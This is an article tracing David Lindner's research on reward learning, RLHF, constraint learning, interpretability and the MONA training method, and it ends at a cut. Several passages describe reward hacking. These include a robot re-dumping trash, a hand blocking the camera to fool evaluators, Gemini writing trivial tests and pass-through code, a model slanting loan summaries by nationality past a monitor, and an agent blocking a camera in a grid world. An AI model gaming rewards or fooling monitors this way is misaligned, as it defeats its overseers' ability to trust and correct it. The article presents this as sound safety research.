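# David Lindner: research career from reward learning at ETH Zurich to Google DeepMind

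## Education and early work with Berkeley researchers, to 2021

David Lindner is a research scientist on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now works on tests and countermeasures for scheming, in which an AI system knowingly and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with its developer's intentions. From 2019 until he finished his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2023, he studied how to convey to a machine what people want from it.

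### Rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. When a cleaning robot acts, for example, the state of the room changes, and a reward function assigns the new state a number. The robot chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as high as possible.

A reward function is easy to write for a board game, where a point for a win is enough, but harder to write for cleaning a room. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a blog article on their joint research, Lindner and Shah (2021) mention a business card with gum stuck to it, which might be trash or a keepsake. They also consider rewarding a robot each time it sweeps up trash. The robot could collect that reward indefinitely by tipping the trash out and sweeping it up again. This is reward hacking,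 which means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. The robot is working correctly, since the repeated sweeping maximizes the score that the designer wrote.

Reward learning means inferring the reward function from human behaviour or judgments instead of writing it by hand. For example, a person might watch pairs of video clips and pick the better one each time. The main constraint is then human time. Lindner and Shah cite a simulated robot that needed 750 such comparisons to learn to run forward. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute (*David Lindner*), written while he was at ETH, Lindner treated this demand on human time as a safety problem. He thought that many existential risks from AI come from the difficulty of specifying objectives for very capable systems, and that systems that learn from human preferences can help only if they stay scalable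 and competitive.

### Degrees and first papers

Lindner has a bachelor's degree in physics from the University of Cologne and a master's in data science from ETH Zurich, according to his speaker page at AMLD, a machine learning conference in Lausanne. The earliest entries on his page in the dblp bibliography are two papers from 2019. One is about cryptocurrency news on social media and has little to do with his later work. The other, a workshop paper, is about faulty rewards.

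*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) studies whether an agent can still learn the right policy when the rewards it observes are wrong in some states. Lindner was one of four authors who contributed equally, and they did much of the work at the second AI Safety Camp. An earlier theorem rules out a general solution, so they assumed that true rewards vary smoothly from state to state, while corrupted ones stick out as spikes. Formally, the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than the distance between those states. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break this rule, marks the violating states as corrupt and replaces their rewards with the lowest values that the remaining states allow.

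The researchers tested this on two small grids where certain cells gave a false reward of 11 instead of 6. A standard learner went straight to a false reward and earned a true total of 48. The new algorithm earned 64, the best possible, but needed about twice as many training episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. The method depends heavily on its assumption, since someone has to supply a distance measure that fits the unknown rewards. The acknowledgements thank Rohin Shah, a Berkeley researcher and Lindner's later co-author, for comments on an early proposal.

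A reward function can also fail by omission. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, a workshop paper and again an equal collaboration, asked what stands in the way of one popular remedy, a penalty on changing the environment. The agent's reward becomes

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward that the designer specified, b is a baseline state (usually the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing), d measures the distance from that baseline, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. All three choices cause trouble. Doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a car on a highway. With the wrong baseline, an agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may afterwards put the vase back, because that brings the world closer to b. If d counts only the mass of a chemical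 plant's waste, oxygen and poison weigh the same. And the useful range of λ can be very narrow, with an idle agent on one side of it and a harmful one on the other.

The penalty is based on an observation from Shah's earlier work: people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to be for the worse. Penalizing every change is a crude way to apply this observation. In his paper with Shah, Lindner tried to work out which changes people would mind.

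### Inferring preferences from a single state

The idea goes back to Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. If the reward function scores only reaching the door, the robot breaks the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so she probably wants it intact. The robot cannot infer her preferences about carpets this way, because the room would look the same whatever they were.

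Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It considers every history that could have ended in the observed state and finds the reward function under which that state is most likely. This is feasible only in tiny grid worlds. RLSP also requires complete knowledge of how the environment behaves and hand-coded features such as the number of broken vases.

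*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) extended the method to continuous environments and learned features. It appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with Lindner as first author. His co-authors, Shah, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper lists Lindner's affiliation as ETH Zurich, but a footnote to his name places the work at CHAI, and CHAI (2020) listed the paper among those by its researchers. Neither document gives his position at CHAI or the dates of his time there.

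The subject suited CHAI's programme, which Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, describes as building machines that are explicitly uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence of them. An intact vase is indirect evidence of this kind because it reflects how people behaved in the past.

The new algorithm, Deep RLSP, begins with features. The agent acts at random in a simulator, and a neural network (a variational autoencoder) learns to encode each state as 30 numbers from which a second network can reconstruct it. These numbers are the features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

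r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θ₃₀φ₃₀(s)

Only the weights θ remain to be inferred. A more flexible reward function would do worse, because one observed state contains so little information. A network that can represent any reward could learn to reward only that exact state.

Simulating the future takes a policy, which picks an action, and an environment model, which gives the next state. The algorithm simulates the past with the inverse of each. The inverse policy predicts which action led to a given state, and the inverse environment model then predicts the state in which that action was taken. Alternating between the two, starting from the observed state s₀, produces a plausible past. Both are neural networks that learn from ordinary forward experience. The inverse policy depends on what the person was trying to achieve, so the algorithm keeps retraining it as its estimate of θ changes.

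The last part is the update of θ. The authors assume a person who is roughly rational, in the sense that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the value it leads to. From this they derive the direction in which to move θ so that s₀ becomes more likely:

change in θ ∝ (average feature totals along the simulated pasts) − (average feature totals along forward runs)

The exact expression also has a term for chance in the environment, which averages out to zero and which the authors drop. In each cycle, the algorithm trains a policy for the current θ, simulates pasts backwards from s₀, and runs the policy forward from where those pasts begin. It then does the subtraction and adjusts θ.

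If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the forward runs break it, while the simulated pasts contain a whole vase because s₀ does. The subtraction then lowers the reward for a broken vase and raises the reward for a whole one. Once the forward runs match the pasts, the difference is zero and θ stops changing. The pasts start at one step and lengthen gradually to ten, which proved crucial in the experiments. Pasts of up to 30 steps gave worse results, probably because small errors in the inverse environment model accumulate.

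### Experiments and limits

The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a pole to balance (the inverted pendulum), a two-legged runner (the Cheetah) and a one-legged jumper (the Hopper). For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, drew 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true reward. The states include joint velocities as well as positions, so a single snapshot of a running Cheetah shows which way it is running.

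The authors knew of no earlier method that trains a policy from a single state. They compared Deep RLSP with GAIL, an established imitation method, which also received the action and the following state for every state supplied. Two stripped-down variants kept the learned features and left out the simulated past. AverageFeatures rewards resemblance to the average of the observed states, and Waypoints rewards resemblance to whichever observed state is closest. With ten input states, the average returns over three runs were:

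| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −10 | −296 |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −80 | −283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 58 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 709 | 784 |

The two Hopper rows give scores for the same policies under different rules for ending a run. Deep RLSP's policies jump and then often fall, which ends the run early under the first rule, whereas GAIL's stand still or topple slowly and so last longer. On the pendulum, an average of 335 with a standard error of 333 means that one of the three runs balanced the pole and the other two dropped it almost at once. Even this result required adding expert runs to the models' training data, because random actions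 never balance the pole.

Simulating the past brought no clear benefit on the running and hopping tasks. On backward running, AverageFeatures beat the full algorithm for every number of input states, scoring 12,443 against 5,730 when given a single state. Lindner and his coauthors explain that one state is enough to specify running very well.

The case for Deep RLSP comes from one of Shah's grid worlds, which Lindner and colleagues reran with hand-coded features. In it, a toy train is running and one of two batteries is gone. AverageFeatures wrongly infers that batteries should not be used up, whereas Deep RLSP reconstructs how the room got that way and infers that the train should keep running.

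The researchers also tested Deep RLSP on two Cheetah skills, balancing on the front leg and making big leaps, which came from an automatic skill-discovery method and have no reward function. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to hop slowly forward on one leg, though it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. It needed 50 states to match the leaping closely, perhaps because many different histories could lead to a body being in mid-air at high speed. Neither stripped-down variant produced anything like the original skills. The comparison with GAIL was less clear. Given one transition, GAIL balanced on a leg and its head and barely moved, but given 50 it leapt slightly more smoothly than Deep RLSP.

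All of these skill comparisons rely on watching videos. The researchers tried to measure similarity by training a classifier to distinguish each imitation from its original, but abandoned the measure when it failed to identify even the visibly bad policies. Two skills judged by eye are weak evidence for a general method, though it was designed for tasks like these.

Deep RLSP trained the skill policies while it was inferring the rewards, with limited optimization. In the appendix's experiments, optimizing the inferred rewards harder made behaviour worse. The leaping Cheetah jumped erratically, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips. This result bears on reward hacking because it shows that a learned reward function, like a handwritten one, can favour unwanted behaviour once an agent optimizes it strongly enough.

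Lindner and Shah acknowledge several practical obstacles. Good inverse models were hard to train, and the method needs more computation than ordinary imitation because it must first construct the demonstrations it imitates. It also assumes that a single person shaped the environment, while most real rooms are shaped by several people who constrain one another. In these experiments, the "human" and "robot" were the same simulated body, so the robot could use the inferred policy directly. They doubt that such simple models would be enough for real-world robotics.

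Some preferences also leave no evidence in the environment. If Bob has been too busy to tidy up, nobody can tell from his messy room how clean he would like it to be. The authors expected information from the environment to considerably reduce, but not eliminate, the need for human supervision.

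## The ETH Zurich doctorate: learning from scarce human feedback, to 2023

Lindner's doctorate was about getting more out of the human supervision that remains necessary. He was in Andreas Krause's Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich. According to AMLD, Katja Hofmann of Microsoft Research co-supervised him as part of the Microsoft Swiss Joint Research Center. His 2023 thesis was titled *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In its acknowledgements, he calls Sebastian Tschiatschek of the University of Vienna a "de facto third advisor" and thanks Matteo Turchetta, Rohin Shah, Ethan Perez and Vladimir Mikulik for showing him how to do good research. Shah and Mikulik later became his co-authors at Google DeepMind.

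### The two questions of the thesis

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training an agent on human evaluations, comparisons or demonstrations instead of a handwritten reward function. When people compare pairs of clips, a model of the reward learns from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the clips. If they are 3 and 2, the formula predicts the person will pick the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

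Lindner asks how to make this approach more sample-efficient, so that it learns well from less feedback. He also asks how to learn constraints from feedback, since people often want an agent to pursue one goal within limits, such as arriving quickly while driving safely. He devotes two papers to each question and restricts the thesis to algorithms, leaving aside how people give feedback.

In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, Lindner linked sample efficiency to existential risk and explained why he prioritized that risk. He saw a "non-negligible chance" that very capable AI systems would arrive within decades and pose such a risk, and he thought that reducing it even slightly had huge expected value.

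### Information Directed Reward Learning

When human answers are scarce, the learner should choose its questions carefully, which researchers call active learning. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues argue that the purpose is to find a good policy, and that an accurate reward function is only a means to it. They therefore think the obvious strategy of asking about whatever the reward model is least sure of wastes questions.

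One example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. A small grid contains a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear, and the robot can make only four moves. Two policies could turn out to be best. Both collect the cherry, but one goes on to the apple and the other to the corn, and neither reaches the pear. The person's opinion of cherries and pears therefore doesn't affect which policy is better. The robot needs to ask only two questions, about the apple and the corn, whereas a method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask four.

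Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) turns this reasoning into a rule. It keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it after each answer. Uncertainty about rewards implies uncertainty about Ĝ(π), the return that a policy π would earn. From a set of candidate policies, IDRL first picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain:

(π₁, π₂) = argmax H(Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D)

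It then picks the question q whose answer ŷ should reveal most about that difference:

q* = argmax I(Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂); (q, ŷ) | D)

D stands for the questions and answers so far. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce that uncertainty on average.

As an invented example, suppose the robot's beliefs about the values of the four foods are independent normal distributions, with a variance of 9 for the cherry, 4 for the apple, 1 for the corn and 9 for the pear. The two policies differ by the value of the apple minus that of the corn, and this difference has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. With normal distributions, the best question is the one that leaves the least variance in the difference. If the answers are exact, asking about the cherry or the pear leaves the variance at 5, asking about the corn reduces it to 4, and asking about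 the apple reduces it to 1. IDRL asks about the apple and then the corn, after which no uncertainty about the difference remains. A method that asked about the foods with the largest variance would begin with the cherry and the pear.

Lindner and his coauthors decided against asking the questions that reveal most about which policy is best, although that might seem more direct. Keeping a distribution over all possible policies is not feasible in general, and this approach could use questions to distinguish between policies that are almost equally good.

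IDRL generates the candidates by Thompson sampling. It draws a reward function at random from its current probability distribution over reward functions, trains a policy for it, and repeats this several times. The extra training makes IDRL slow. Its reward model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction and allows exact calculation of both steps. For larger problems, IDRL uses a neural network with approximate uncertainties.

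The clearest results came from two simulated robots, a Swimmer and an Ant, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program that knew the true reward function rated short clips in place of a human. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, which is how far the learned policy's return fell below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method of choosing questions | Swimmer | Ant |
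|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Largest expected improvement on the best reward seen | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

On the Swimmer task, IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall than those of competing methods, which supports the idea behind IDRL. But Lindner and colleagues designed the corridor tasks themselves, because a Gaussian process learns the simulator's standard running tasks too easily. They also had to leave out two competing methods that account for the agent's possible behaviour, one because it was too slow and the other because it cannot use ratings of clips. A full IDRL run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

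The advantage was smaller in a driving simulation, where IDRL only slightly outperformed the method that seeks the most information about the reward. The neural-network version learned faster than its rivals on average over eight standard tasks, with 1,400 simulated comparisons in each. But on a few of those tasks, including the running Cheetah, it did worse than asking random questions. Lindner and his co-authors recommend IDRL where human answers cost more than computing time, but warn that a reward model built to find a good policy in one environment may not carry over to another.

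In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lindner, Krause and Ramponi studied how an agent should explore an unknown environment when it infers a reward function from an expert's recommended actions. In their example, an adviser prefers treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The agent can interpret this advice only after learning what the paths are like. Their algorithm, AceIRL, explores where it expects to remove the most uncertainty about policies that might still be optimal. Lindner and his coauthors proved that in the worst case AceIRL needs as many samples, up to logarithmic factors, as uniform sampling by an agent that can test any state at will. In a simulated version of the example with four paths, AceIRL reached a set level of performance after 10,780 samples on average, compared with 17,840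 for random exploration. It had no clear advantage on two of the simpler test problems. The method works only with a finite number of states and actions, and it has to solve an optimization problem before each round of exploration.

### Learning constraints

The usual way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The weight of the penalty then has to suit the task, a problem Lindner had already met in his work on side effects. A constraint instead sets a limit that the agent may not exceed, no matter how much reward it would gain.

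*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022), by Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, compared penalties with constraints in a driving simulation. With a penalty tuned for keeping a steady speed, the car failed to pull over when the task changed, because the penalty was too strong. When three vehicles blocked the road, it tried to drive between them. The constrained car pulled over in the first case and stopped in the second, without retuning. The paper then examined how to learn such a constraint when the reward is already known. A cookie maker, for instance, can calculate a recipe's calories but needs customer trials to learn whether people like it. The paper's algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning, tests only options that might still be the best permitted choice. It drops an option once the data show that it breaks the constraint or that a permitted option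 has a higher reward. In the driving task it needed fewer queries than the alternatives, but it still took about 100,000 to guarantee a correct result. Narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals cut this to about 1,000 and still gave correct answers in the tests, but removed the guarantee. Even 1,000 judgments is a lot to ask of a person, and the theory covers only a single constraint.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which learns from demonstrations without asking people questions. It builds on the observation that drivers have different destinations and tastes but obey the same rules. Given a set of safe demonstrations, CoCoRL works out what else must be safe, without knowing what each driver was trying to achieve.

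It describes each policy by its expected features f(π), a list of totals such as time spent speeding, in which later moments count for less. The main assumption is that every constraint is linear in these totals:

φ · f(π) ≤ ξ

The weights φ and the limit ξ are unknown. If two policies π₁ and π₂ both satisfy the constraint, then so does any mixture of them, because for every λ between 0 and 1

φ · (λf(π₁) + (1 − λ)f(π₂)) = λ φ · f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ · f(π₂) ≤ ξ

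Suppose the features are minutes of fast driving and minutes of following another car closely. One demonstration has totals of (6, 2) and the other (2, 4). The rule, which the learner does not know, is that fast minutes plus twice the close minutes may not exceed 10. Both demonstrations come to 10. An equal mixture of them has totals of (4, 3), which also comes to 10, so it is safe. The learner can conclude this without knowing the rule, because the mixture is safe under every linear rule that both drivers obeyed. A policy with totals of (6, 4) does not exceed the highest value seen for either feature, but it comes to 14 and breaks the rule. CoCoRL excludes it because it is not a mixture of the demonstrations.

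CoCoRL also excludes (3, 3), which the rule would allow. Lindner and his coauthors proved that this caution is unavoidable, because for any policy outside the mixtures, there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations and forbid that policy. More demonstrations enlarge the safe set. With many demonstrations, the mixtures fill a solid shape in the space of features, and its flat sides become the inferred constraints. A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can then optimize any new reward within these constraints.

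The paper also explains why inferring an ordinary reward function from the drivers is not enough. Suppose a fast but risky shortcut is acceptable on at most half of all trips. The best permitted policy is to toss a coin between the shortcut and the slower route. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must assign both routes equal value, so it also makes taking the shortcut every time optimal, which breaks the rule.

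Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way intersection, using artificial demonstrations optimized for different rewards under the same constraints. Its policies were safe regardless of the number of demonstrations, and with about 200 they also earned high returns. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and did not keep safe distances. CoCoRL's policies remained safe when the researchers applied constraints learned from left and right turns to driving straight on, and when they replaced defensive drivers with aggressive ones.

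This safety record comes partly from a fallback. When the optimizer found no policy inside the safe set, which happened when the set was small, the car stood still before the intersection and earned no reward. An idealized imitator that chose the best of the demonstrated policies outperformed CoCoRL on the original task, but it did much worse on the new task and became unsafe among aggressive drivers. The guarantee depends on someone supplying the right features and on every demonstration being safe, since a single reckless driver in the data would make reckless driving part of the safe set.

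### Doubts about the human in the loop

All four papers used a program in place of a human. The program sometimes made random errors but had no systematic biases. Lindner published a critique of this assumption about human error while working on these methods.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object to the model of human choice that Deep RLSP also used, which takes its name from statistical physics:

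P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

A larger β means a more reliable chooser. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case of two options with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the model as widely used and mentions Lindner and El-Assady among its critics. The model treats people's mistakes as random, so they average out over many answers. Biases do not, so someone who always gives too much weight to the end of a clip will skew the reward model however many clips they judge.

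Lindner and El-Assady argue that a realistic model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but still judge it competently. A doctor may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and anyone's motivation can fade during a long session. The paper lists 18 research questions, many of which need psychologists as well as computer scientists, but contains no experiments or new algorithm. Lindner and El-Assady concede that better models of people will probably make reinforcement learning harder. Lindner later helped to build RLHF-Blender (2023), an interface for experiments with different kinds of feedback and the human factors that affect them.

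The critique applies to his own work. CoCoRL's safety guarantee requires only that the demonstrations be safe, but one of the two proofs that it eventually finds the best safe policy assumes Boltzmann demonstrators. IDRL is vulnerable to human error because it asks so few questions. If the person in the food example misjudges the apple, the robot may choose the wrong policy and have no reason to ask again.

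By 2023, RLHF had become the main method for turning language models into assistants, so its weaknesses mattered outside robotics. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), which Lindner wrote with 31 co-authors, surveys these weaknesses. It separates problems that better RLHF could solve from fundamental ones, which require another method or additional safeguards.

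The thesis makes progress on some of these problems. The survey treats the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental, so a method like IDRL can ease it but not remove it. The survey also warns that active learning with neural networks relies on confidence estimates that can be unreliable. This might help explain the uneven results of IDRL's neural version, although the IDRL paper suggests that the cause may have been the set of questions the method had to choose from. Learned constraints can express limits that a single reward function represents badly.

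The thesis does not address some other problems. Its methods learn one person's preferences or the rules a group shares, but evaluators of language models often disagree. The studies Casper and colleagues cite found agreement rates of 63% to 77%, and combining such judgments into one reward function favours the majority. Comparisons also don't show how much better one option is than another. Suppose evaluators always value option A at 1, but recognize option B's value of 10 in only 40% of cases and otherwise see it as worthless. They will choose A 60% of the time, although B is worth more on average.

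Choosing better questions also does not help when the evaluator cannot judge the answer. The survey describes a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, because the evaluators saw only a flat image and could not tell the difference. In another experiment, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues expected this problem to be worst with systems that surpass human abilities, because people's mistakes in judging them are very hard to model.

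## The move to DeepMind and the MONA training method, 2022 to 2025

Lindner was working with DeepMind researchers before he finished his doctorate. His AMLD speaker page describes him as a doctoral student at ETH Zurich in 2022. His profile on the forum LessWrong lists two posts from 1 November of that year, *Clarifying AI X-risk* and *Threat Model Literature Review*, about threat models, which are accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe. The profile calls him an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind but does not say where he worked when the posts appeared. In January 2023, Synced's *Meet Tracr* described the team behind his next paper as coming from ETH Zurich and DeepMind. A revised version of that paper from November 2023 lists all six authors under Google DeepMind and gives a Google email address for Lindner, so he had joined by then. None of these documents gives his starting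 date or first position.

### Tracr

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network computes its answers. They have trouble checking their conclusions because nobody knows for certain what procedure a trained network has learned. To address this, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a known program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can then apply an interpretability tool to the network and compare the resulting explanation with the program.

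One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention layer, which combines information from different positions, then averages the marks up to the current one. Each variable has its own place among the 14 numbers that the network passes from layer to layer.

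Trained networks, by contrast, appear to store many features in overlapping dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Lindner designed and ran the experiments on superposition, training a matrix to compress the 14 numbers into fewer. Six were enough for the letter-counting program. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. It encoded positions differently from the original, so the source program no longer described exactly what the network did.

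Vladimir Mikulik, whom Lindner thanks in his thesis, proposed the idea, and Lindner led the project. Lindner and his coauthors do not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way. They regard compiled networks as a minimum test for interpretability tools, since a tool that works on such simple networks may still fail on real ones.

### Stand-ins for the human judge

Two other papers again addressed the shortage of human feedback. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a model trained on images and text as the reward function, without further training for the task, so a person can describe the task in a sentence instead of comparing hundreds of clips. It appeared at ICLR in 2024, and the dblp bibliography lists Lindner as the last of its five authors.

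That saves labour, but it doesn't help when the evaluator cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors are called scalable oversight. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested two of these methods, using weaker language models in place of human judges. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can question it. Lindner was one of the paper's eleven authors, but not one of its two lead authors.

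Across nine sets of questions, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Consultancy was easy to beat, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone when the debaters had read an article that the judge had not, except with the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, including on mathematics and logic questions, debate brought little or no benefit.

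The results were more encouraging when the strong model chose which answer to defend. Judges tended to accept a consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In debates they caught many more of the wrong choices, but also rejected some right ones. The purpose of the proposal, however, is to train the models with the judge's verdicts as reward. Kenton and colleagues only prompted the models to debate, and left the training for later work.

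### How MONA works

While debate is meant to improve the judge, Lindner's next major project was designed on the assumption that the judge would still miss things, and it changed what training encourages. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, each insufficient alone. The paper came out in January 2025 and appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

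The MONA paper illustrates the problem with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which once played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Because the reward in Go is exactly right, a strategy that wins is good even if it baffles people. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

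Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximize

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here r is the reward, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later rewards less weight, and E averages over what might happen. MONA replaces everything after the first term:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The immediate reward is rᴵ. The second term, rᴬ, is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, which must be made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but training favours only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. RLHF for chatbots is close to this when people rate one response at a time.

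Suppose an action earns no reward now but makes a hack possible ten steps later. The first formula includes the reward from the hack in the action's score, so training reinforces the action. The second formula leaves that reward out, so the action scores well only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who sees no use for the action has no reason to approve.

The paper makes this precise with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward it considers when choosing the action. In ordinary training, such chains run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they stop at the current state, its reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore still has one incentive, to make its action look better to the overseer than it is.

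A small grid world called Camera Dropbox shows the difference in numbers. An agent gets 1 point for each box that it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. It should push in one box, after which a camera sees the box and ends the run. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push in both. As an illustration, suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20:

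- intended route: 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94
- hack: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

Ordinary training favours the hack, and would at any path length, because runs last at most 50 steps, which limits the hack's penalty to 0.50.

For MONA, let the approval be the return that an agent following the intended route could still earn from the next position. A first step towards the hole leaves 5 steps to go, while a first step towards blocking the camera leaves 7:

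- towards the hole: −0.01 + (1 − 0.05) = 0.94
- towards blocking the camera: −0.01 + (1 − 0.07) = 0.92

The agent heads for the hole. The second box never enters the calculation.

In the experiments, agents trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, unlike agents that optimized over enough future steps. The researchers also started one experiment with an agent that always hacked. MONA training removed this behavior, which shows that the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack. However, the approval in these tests came from a computed ideal policy, which no real overseer has.

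### Experiments with a language model

The test-driven development experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of Gemini, which training did not change, scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The model earned reward when its code passed its own tests, with a small penalty for length. Gemini was already so good at such problems that the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training.

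Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the earlier step of writing the tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was hacking heavily. Given the task of sorting a list, it wrote ten identical tests using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. On average, the ordinarily trained model earned more of the reward it was optimizing, while the MONA model did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither had seen. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

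A second experiment used loan applications. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income minus expenses did so only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher because the model learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively than otherwise identical applicants of the other, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this.

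The same task shows why the overseer must not base approval on outcomes. In one version, the researchers calculated the approval by giving the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and scoring its decision. Hacking returned, even though training still optimized one step at a time, because a summary with a slanted tone led the frozen model to the "correct" decision and so raised the summary's own score. This restored the link to later rewards that MONA is supposed to cut. If an overseer played out every action in the real environment and approved it according to the final reward, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

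Lindner was one of four core contributors to the MONA paper. According to the contribution statement, he was responsible for the test-driven development research, which built on a pilot by David Elson and Ian Goodfellow. Lindner also led the formalism, the theoretical results and the implementation of the algorithms, and managed Caleb Biddulph, who designed and ran the grid-world experiments. Sebastian Farquhar led the team, wrote most of the paper and set the project's initial goals with Rohin Shah.

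### Limits and objections

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each expected test and returned the stored answer. Only the penalty on code length kept this from being the best strategy. The MONA paper argues that single steps are easier to evaluate, so a designer should choose the largest step that people can still judge accurately. For a very capable system, that step might be inconveniently small.

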